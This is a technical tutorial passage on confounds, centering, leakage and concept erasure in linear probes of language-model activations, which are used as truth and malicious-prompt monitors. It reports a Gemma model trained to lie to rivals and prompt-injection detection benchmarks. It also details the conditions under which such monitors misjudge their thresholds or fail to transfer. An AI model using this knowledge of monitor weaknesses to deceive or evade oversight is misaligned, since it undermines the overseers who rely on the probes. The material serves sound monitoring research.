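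CCS needs both completions of a question to compute its loss, so it keeps pairs together. Pairs are more likely to be separated when someone pools the completions and trains a supervised probe on a random split. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for finding leaks in biomedical machine learning, warns more generally against dividing one patient's records between training and test sets, because the model may recognize the patient. In paired truth data without centering, recognizing the city would lower accuracy, because the city's other statement has the opposite label. After centering within each pair, recognizing the city raises accuracy instead.

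### Accuracies below chance in brain imaging

Neuroscientists encountered the same effect in decoding, where they train classifiers to read a property from brain scans. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted the gender of 217 people from the structure of their brains. Men have larger brains on average, and gender and brain size had a correlation of about 0.6 in these data. To test whether the scans differed in anything besides size, they fitted a regression of each measurement on brain size and subtracted the predicted value. When the confound has only two values, this is equivalent to centering each group.

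They fit the regression on the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test data. Performance fell significantly below chance in every analysis of white matter and in some analyses of gray matter. A classifier with no signal should perform at chance, so the procedure was producing wrong answers. In simulations with no signal, performance fell further as the confound became more correlated with the label and as the number of measurements grew, reaching 0 percent accuracy with a perfect correlation and 1,000 measurements.

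As in the single-label result, a confound that coincides with the label makes the regression subtract each class's own mean, so the items in each class sum to zero over the whole dataset. If the true items in the test data lie slightly above their class mean, those in the training data must lie slightly below it, and the classifier learns the difference backwards.

Snoek and colleagues fixed this by fitting the regression on the training data alone, separately for each split, and applying it unchanged to the test data. Performance was then at chance on simulated noise, and on the brain scans it was above chance but lower than without the correction. For centering, the equivalent is to compute group means from training items only.

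As an alternative to regression, they also tried discarding people until gender and brain size were nearly uncorrelated. This removed 40 to 46 percent of the sample, yet performance often went up. In a simulation chosen to show the effect clearly, the classifier had been wrong on 75 percent of the discarded items and only 20 percent of those kept, so discarding items made the test easier. Balancing a truth dataset by dropping statements according to a confound such as length could inflate a probe's accuracy in the same way.

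Splitting data into training and test sets can unbalance a balanced design even without any subtraction. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with four runs and two conditions, A and B, in which each condition comes first in two of the runs. The measurement depends only on the order and is 10 for the first trial of a run and 20 for the second. Both conditions average 15, so a comparison of averages correctly finds no difference. But if we hold out a run where A measured 10 and B measured 20, the other three runs average 16.7 for A and 13.3 for B. A classifier trained on them learns that A is higher and gets both held-out trials wrong. The same happens whichever run is held out, so the accuracy is 0 percent. Holding out two runs with opposite orders brings it to 50 percent.

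### Corrections that use the labels

Subtracting the midpoint between a group's true and false averages uses the labels. Genomics tools offer a similar correction that estimates batch offsets and group differences together, then removes only the offsets. Nygaard and colleagues examined what happens when a later analysis treats the corrected measurements as if there had been no batches.

The estimated offset is right on average but contains an error, which affects every item in the batch. In a dataset that is mostly true, most of this error goes to the true class, where it looks like a difference from the false class. In each of datasets A and B, the difference between the true and false averages has a variance of $1/80 + 1/20 = 1/16$ for unit noise. Averaging the two estimates gives a variance of 1/32. An analysis that ignores the split between datasets and counts only 100 true and 100 false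 items would give $1/100 + 1/100 = 1/50$. The real variance is 1.56 times as large, so a significance test meant to give 5 percent false positives gives about 12 percent. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions doesn't change the factor, and with samples this large it doesn't change the false positive rate either.

Nygaard and colleagues examined a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, in which some batches contained only one of the two drugs. When they followed the published procedure and corrected the data for batch differences first, they found 2,011 genes whose activity differed between the drugs. When they instead included the batches in the statistical model, they found 11. Some of the other 2,000 differences may be real, because an unbalanced design also makes real differences hard to detect. But the same kind of correction also produced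 too many significant results when applied to random numbers. In a second experiment with less unbalanced batches, they found 1,003 differences when they corrected the data first and 377 when they included the batches in the model.

Nonlinear classifiers can extract much more from a correction like this. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) shuffled every feature in a dataset of bank customers to destroy any relation to the label. They then used the label itself as the confound, so the correction subtracted each class's own mean. A small decision tree had an AUROC of 0.52 before the correction and 0.98 after it.

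If a feature that is always 0 or 1 averages 0.50 among true items and 0.52 among false ones, subtracting these means leaves values of −0.50 and +0.50 for true items and −0.52 and +0.48 for false ones. A decision tree can now recover the label, because each value occurs in only one class. A linear probe can't do this with one such feature, because the classes alternate along the number line and no single threshold separates them. Hamdan and colleagues found similar gains for several kinds of nonlinear model, including small neural networks on 7 of 10 standard datasets. Replacing a linear probe with a neural network therefore makes centering riskier, especially when the groups almost coincide with the labels.

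The experiment also needed each test customer's label to decide which mean to subtract. This is an extreme case, but centering test data by group always requires knowing the group. If a dataset's name is available at test time and most of its statements are true, the choice of mean also carries information about the label.

### A threshold taken from the test data

Marks and Tegmark appear to have subtracted the test set's own mean. If the test set is balanced, this leaks the right threshold to the probe, even though it uses no labels. A monitor that checks a language model's activations while the model is in use receives one input at a time, so it has no such mean to subtract.

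The loss of accuracy depends on how far the new offset is from the old one and on the share of true inputs. Suppose true and false statements are 2 apart along a probe's direction, with unit noise, and a new topic shifts both by −1. The table compares three ways of centering, each followed by a threshold at zero.

| Mean subtracted | Accuracy, half of inputs true | Accuracy, 99% of inputs true |
|---|---|---|
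| Training mean | 74% | 50% |
| Test set's own mean | 84% | 51% |
| Midpoint between true and false inputs | 84% | 84% |

On the balanced test set, centering on the set's own mean raises accuracy by ten points to 84 percent, the same as centering on the class midpoint, which takes labels to find. A paper that reported only the 84 percent would overstate how well a monitor could do with its training mean. A larger shift would widen the gap, because accuracy with the training mean would fall towards 50 percent while accuracy with the test set's own mean stayed at 84. When 99 percent of the inputs are true, the test set's own mean is hardly better than the training mean, and a monitor using it would flag about half of all true statements as false.

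Centering on the test set is legitimate if you only want to know whether the direction transfers. It doesn't change the AUROC within a dataset, and accuracy after centering roughly measures what AUROC does. Centering is also legitimate when the application processes items in a batch, as when an auditor scores an archive of stored conversations all at once. But the archive must have about as many true items as false ones, and the auditor needs some reason to believe it does.

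A monitor can also use a fixed mean, computed in advance from the activations of unlabeled inputs from the new source. In the example, 50 inputs from a balanced source would place the threshold to within about 0.2, which is small compared with the distance of 2 between the classes. An evaluation can imitate this by computing the mean on one part of the new dataset and measuring accuracy on another, with the true share that the monitor would encounter in use.

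Updating the mean continuously is riskier. If a source whose statements were half true starts to produce only false ones, the running average shifts toward the mean of the false statements. Once the old inputs have dropped out of the average, the monitor labels about half of the false statements true, as it would in any centered dataset with only one label.

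## Testing whether centering helped, and what can replace it

A probe can score high accuracy after centering because it detects truth, because half the test statements happen to be true, or because information leaked out of the training data. Five checks help distinguish these explanations, using only the activations, labels and dataset names that a supervised probe already uses.

### Predicting the dataset from the activations

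If a linear classifier can't predict which dataset a text comes from, the datasets have nearly the same mean and centering has little to remove. Usually the classifier does very well. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained one on Llama-3.1-8B activations for 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. It identified the right dataset for 89 percent of the prompts, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. So a probe could use the differences between dataset means, though this result alone doesn't show that it does.

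After centering, the same test is nearly uninformative on the data used to compute the means. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves that linear classifiers can't improve on a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same mean. Centering gives every dataset a mean of zero, so a linear classifier can't distinguish the datasets better than a constant guess would, even if they still differ in other ways.

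In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) took activations of faces from four image models and equalized the means for one attribute at a time, such as smiling. A linear classifier for that attribute then had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the same images and 0.54 to 0.55 on new ones, but a small neural network still reached 0.86 to 0.90 on new images.

The test after centering therefore needs new items and both a linear and a nonlinear classifier. The group means should come only from training items, because otherwise the linear classifier falls below chance, as it did with the brain scans. If only the nonlinear classifier succeeds, the datasets differ in something other than their means, such as their spread. A neural network probe could use that difference even though a linear probe might not.

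Running the test on true statements alone also helps. In the example with datasets A (80 percent true) and B (20 percent true), centering puts A's true statements at +0.4 on the truth coordinate and B's at +1.6. A linear classifier can't tell A from B over all statements, but the truth coordinate separates their true statements with an AUROC of 0.80. In the additive model, this pattern means that the two datasets have different shares of true statements.

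### Reporting accuracy in three ways

When a paper tests a probe on a new dataset, it should report accuracy without centering, after subtracting a mean from the training data, and after subtracting the new dataset's own mean. It should also report AUROC within the new dataset.

If accuracy rises when the dataset's own mean replaces the training mean, the direction transfers but the threshold doesn't. If accuracy differs between no centering and centering with training means, centering the training data changed the probe. If AUROC within the dataset is low, the direction doesn't transfer.

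### Resampling the test data

Accuracy on a balanced test set doesn't measure how a centered probe behaves on an unbalanced one. Randomly dropping true or false statements gives test sets that are, say, 10, 50 and 90 percent true. If the truth coordinate is ±1 with unit noise and centering on the test set determines the threshold, the probe labels 47.5 percent of statements true when 10 percent are, and 52.5 percent when 90 percent are. With the threshold at the midpoint between the classes, it would label 23 and 77 percent true.

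The most revealing version of the test is to drop all the false statements. If the probe still labels half of the remaining statements false, centering created that split.

### Shuffling labels within each dataset

Shuffling the labels within each dataset keeps its number of true items the same, so the offsets remain as useful for predicting the label as before. But it destroys any relation between the label and the rest of the activation. If the whole procedure is then repeated, from centering to testing, any accuracy that remains can't come from the probe detecting truth.

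With datasets A and B, least squares without centering is 88 percent accurate on the real labels and 80 percent accurate on the shuffled ones. It does well on the shuffled labels because it can still classify everything in A as true and everything in B as false. With centering and a threshold at zero, those accuracies fall to 71 and 50 percent. Centering therefore lowers accuracy on the real labels but raises the margin over the shuffled labels from 8 to 21 points, which is evidence that the centered probe relies more on truth.

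The same check can also detect leaks. In the last section, a probe classified held-out members of 100 centered pairs of pure noise with 99.9 percent accuracy. Swapping the two labels in a random half of the pairs would destroy any real signal but leave that accuracy unchanged, which would show that it came from a leak.

Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how far above 0.5 an AUROC must be to count as better than chance. When He et al. set this threshold using permuted labels, it was 0.523 for their face images and 0.579 for a set of chest X-rays where one group had only 34 images per test fold.

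### Holding out whole datasets

The checks so far can all use datasets that the probe was trained on. Holding out a whole dataset tests whether the probe works on an offset absent from its training data, as it usually must in practice.

Fomin tested probes that detect malicious prompts, including jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. The benchmark had about 105,000 prompts, and each dataset in turn served as the test set for a probe trained on all the others. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 with an ordinary random split to 0.912 with held-out datasets. On three other models, it dropped by 8 to 17 points.

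| Dataset | Accuracy, seen in training | Accuracy, held out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The threshold was part of the problem. On the probe's scale from 0 to 1, the best threshold was 0.01 for two of the datasets and 0.73 for another, a difference of 5.6 in log-odds. Offsets don't explain all of this difference. In one of the two datasets with a best threshold of 0.01, 95 percent of the prompts are malicious, so flagging nearly everything works well whatever the offset. The other, deepset, is only 37 percent malicious, so it is better evidence of an offset. The 0.73 threshold matters little, because using the default of 0.5 on that dataset lowered F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, by less than one point.

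Offsets don't explain all the errors, because the probes also sometimes ranked prompts poorly within a dataset. In the six datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. The overall AUROC of 0.912 is harder to interpret because it pools scores from different probes and compares prompts across datasets.

Centering each held-out dataset on its own mean would have worked poorly. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the 17 were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. Centering would have made the probe flag about half of each of those 11, yet the uncentered probe was already 99.6 percent accurate on one of the harmless ones.

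Holding out a dataset is a weaker test of generalization when the training data includes a similar one. The benchmark had two datasets of plainly harmful requests, and the probes averaged 71 percent accuracy on them when Fomin held out one dataset at a time. When both were held out together, accuracy fell to 45 percent. Duplicates are also worth checking for, since Fomin found that 10.5 percent of prompts, all harmless, appeared word for word in more than one dataset.

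### When the confound and the label coincide

No check on a single dataset can detect a confound that always agrees with the label, and no subtraction can remove it. Suppose every statement in one dataset is true and every statement in another is false. Their means are $m_1 + t$ and $m_2 - t$. For any vector $v$, the replacements

$$t \to t + v, \qquad m_1 \to m_1 - v, \qquad m_2 \to m_2 + v$$

leave both means unchanged, so the data fit every choice of truth direction equally well. Shuffling labels within each dataset changes nothing here, because all its labels are the same.

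The confound can also coincide with the label inside one balanced dataset. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game to study this case. The model's prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Under the rules, the model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. With allies, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, so a probe trained on those conversations could be detecting either.

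Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals in every evaluated conversation, then fitted truth probes to its last layer. Probes fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, averaged across three separately trained copies of the model. The same probes had an AUROC of 0.994 when scored on detecting the prescribed answer. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for the true bit.

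The second set of probes shows that the information was still present, but doesn't rule out that the model treats it differently when lying. The prompt states the bit, so the probes may only be reading a retained copy of it. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth, and centering the conversations with rivals would not have changed that number.

Perfect aliasing doesn't guarantee that a probe will fail. Two other models ended up giving rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and on those models the probes fitted only on conversations with allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Jayabahu acknowledges that the comparison is also flawed, because the probes fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals had about twice as many training examples. More conversations with allies could have made the ally-only probes less noisy, but could not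 have separated the two labels, which are identical in those conversations.

In another experiment, Jayabahu tested an instructed Llama-3.1-8B with 14 versions of the system prompt and fitted a new probe for each, using allies only. The probes' AUROC with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts had reversed the model's representation of truth. The AUROC of a single probe, fitted once on another version and kept fixed, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Studies that compare prompts or training stages should therefore include a fixed probe, because a change in a refitted probe can look like a change in the model.

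### Matched pairs and crossed designs

The surest way to separate a confound from the label is to collect data in which they vary independently. In a matched pair, one item is true, one is false and everything else is as similar as possible. The difference within a pair is

$$x^+ - x^- = 2t + b + \text{noise},$$

where $b$ is any systematic difference that the matching failed to remove. The group's offset cancels in every pair, so the true share no longer matters.

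In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) used matched pairs to grade the risk in questions that cancer patients typed into a hospital's search box. They fitted separate probes for medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity. For the two urgency probes, a language model rewrote harmless questions as urgent ones on the same topic, and each probe's direction was the average difference between the two versions. Each topic appeared in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so recognizing a training topic could not improve a probe's results.

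Topic accounted for 12 and 22 percent of the variance in the two urgency scores, compared with 81 percent for topic sensitivity, which had no matched pairs. The comparison overstates what matching achieves, since a topic's sensitivity depends on the topic by definition. But Řeháček and colleagues also found that the sensitivity probe mostly separated clinical questions from administrative ones, as one would expect from subtracting a general average of administrative questions.

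Matching was difficult. The search logs contained only 28 medical emergencies and two statements of suicidal intent, so nearly all the urgent training questions were synthetic. A matching harmless question existed for 79 percent of the medical emergencies and 54 percent of the psychological ones. For the rest, the method mostly subtracted the mean of the harmless questions in the same topic, which is a form of centering. Řeháček and colleagues asked the language model to preserve length and style in the rewrites, but the rewrites may still differ from the originals in either, and any such difference would become part of $b$.

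Matched pairs correct the direction but not the threshold, which can still be wrong for a new topic.

A crossed design includes every combination of label and confound without requiring matched texts. For example, training on allies and rivals together is a crossed design because each group contains both values of the bit. The offsets then cancel in a mass-mean direction, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional two-valued confound. Randomizing a confound avoids having to list every combination. Jayabahu had the model answer with one of two letters and randomly reassigned the letters' meanings for every conversation.

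Neither design is possible when one combination doesn't exist or nobody can label it. For instance, if a model has never been caught lying to a rival, there may be no such conversations to include. If the labels are available but the groups are unknown, cluster normalization may identify the groups, with the risks described earlier.

### Projecting out the dataset means

Centering needs the name of the dataset that each text comes from. Projection doesn't. It takes the differences between the dataset means and the overall mean $\mu$, finds perpendicular unit vectors that span them, puts these in the columns of a matrix $U$, and removes that part of every activation:

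$$x \to x - UU^{\top}(x - \mu).$$

With $k$ datasets, this deletes at most $k - 1$ of the 4,096 dimensions. It works on a single input from an unknown source, but it removes a new dataset's offset only if that offset lies within the deleted dimensions.

The price is that projection deletes all variation along those dimensions, whereas centering only shifts each dataset. Suppose A and B lie at $+h$ and $-h$ on the topic coordinate. Their means are $(0.6, h)$ and $(-0.6, -h)$, because the different true shares contribute ±0.6 on truth. The fraction of the truth direction's squared length that projection removes is

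$$\frac{0.36}{0.36 + h^2}.$$

At $h = 5$, as in the original example, the loss is about 1 percent. At $h = 0.6$ it is 50 percent, and the best AUROC a linear probe can reach within either dataset falls from 0.92 to 0.84. At $h = 0$, the datasets differ only in how many of their statements are true, and projection removes truth completely. If half the statements in each dataset were true, the means would differ only on topic, and projection would leave truth intact.

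Fomin tried a related projection on the malicious-prompt probes, deleting 16 directions that a classifier used to tell the datasets apart. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. But the changes on individual datasets were much larger: accuracy rose by 21 points on a dataset of attacks in emails and fell by 34 points on a dataset of attacks on tool-using agents. Because eleven datasets each contain only one class, directions that identify a dataset inevitably contain information about the label too. The contrastive covariance projection of Xenos and colleagues doesn't need dataset labels, but it has to use several other classes to estimate which variation is irrelevant.

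### Least-squares concept erasure

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is a more careful projection. It subtracts the overall mean, rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, deletes the directions that are correlated with the concept, and undoes the rescaling:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}P\,W(x - \mu).$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations, $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and $P$ projects onto the directions to delete. If the concept is dataset identity, LEACE gives all datasets the same mean. Among all affine maps that do this, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

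The smaller change matters most when the model goes on computing with the edited activations. Erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-7B this way raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while an older method based on perpendicular projection raised it to 3.24. A linear probe fitted afterwards without a penalty on its weights makes identical predictions under either method, because both remove the same mean differences.

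The paper also derives a version of LEACE for when every item's concept label is known. It subtracts what a regression on the label predicts, then adds back the overall mean. If the labels are dataset names, the prediction for each item is its dataset's mean, so this version is centering plus a constant. Centering is therefore the smallest change that equalizes the dataset means when the names are available, and standard LEACE can replace it when they are not.

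Equalizing the means is the wrong goal when truth is correlated with the dataset. A score that depended only on truth would average 1.2 higher in A than in B because A has more true statements. Centering, projection and LEACE all force that difference to zero, so either the truth signal disappears or the scores of equally true statements depend on their dataset. He and colleagues prove this in general for linear scores with two classes and two groups.

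They measured this effect on 19,237 chest X-rays by erasing the concept of a chest tube and probing for a collapsed lung. Doctors use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so 88 percent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of the others. LEACE reduced the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. The AUROC of a small neural network fell by only 0.02, so most of the information remained, but in a form that a linear probe could not use.

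He and colleagues also tested simple mean subtraction, which removes the overall difference between images with and without a tube, as centering the two groups would. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network then detected the tube better than it had from the original activations. The subtraction had removed part of the diagnosis signal from one group relative to the other, and the resulting shift made the tube easier to detect.

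Their remedy is to erase the difference within each class. In the additive model, the true statements of A average $m_A + t$ and those of B average $m_B + t$, so the truth component $t$ cancels and their difference is $m_A - m_B$. The false statements give the same difference. Deleting only this direction kept the AUROC for collapsed lungs at 0.865 and made the tube about as hard to detect within each diagnosis as LEACE did. On the face images, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly correlated, the advantage across all pairs was too small to pass the planned significance test.

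Erasing within classes requires truth labels in every dataset and enough items of each class, so it can't be used on datasets with only one label. In the X-ray study, one of the directions depended on about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, even though each activation had 768 dimensions.

### Choosing a control

| Situation | Suitable control | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels known, each dataset about half true | Subtract each dataset's mean, computed from training items | Doesn't remove confounds that vary inside a dataset |
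| Labels known, true shares differ | Class midpoints for the threshold, erasure within classes for the direction | Needs enough items of both classes in every dataset |
| True shares unknown | A direction from matched pairs or a crossed design, with AUROC as the measure | The threshold still needs a few labeled items from the new source |
| One label per dataset | New data that supply the missing label | No subtraction can replace the missing data |
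| Inputs scored one at a time | A mean or projection fixed in advance, tested on held-out datasets | A new source may have an offset that the fixed correction misses |
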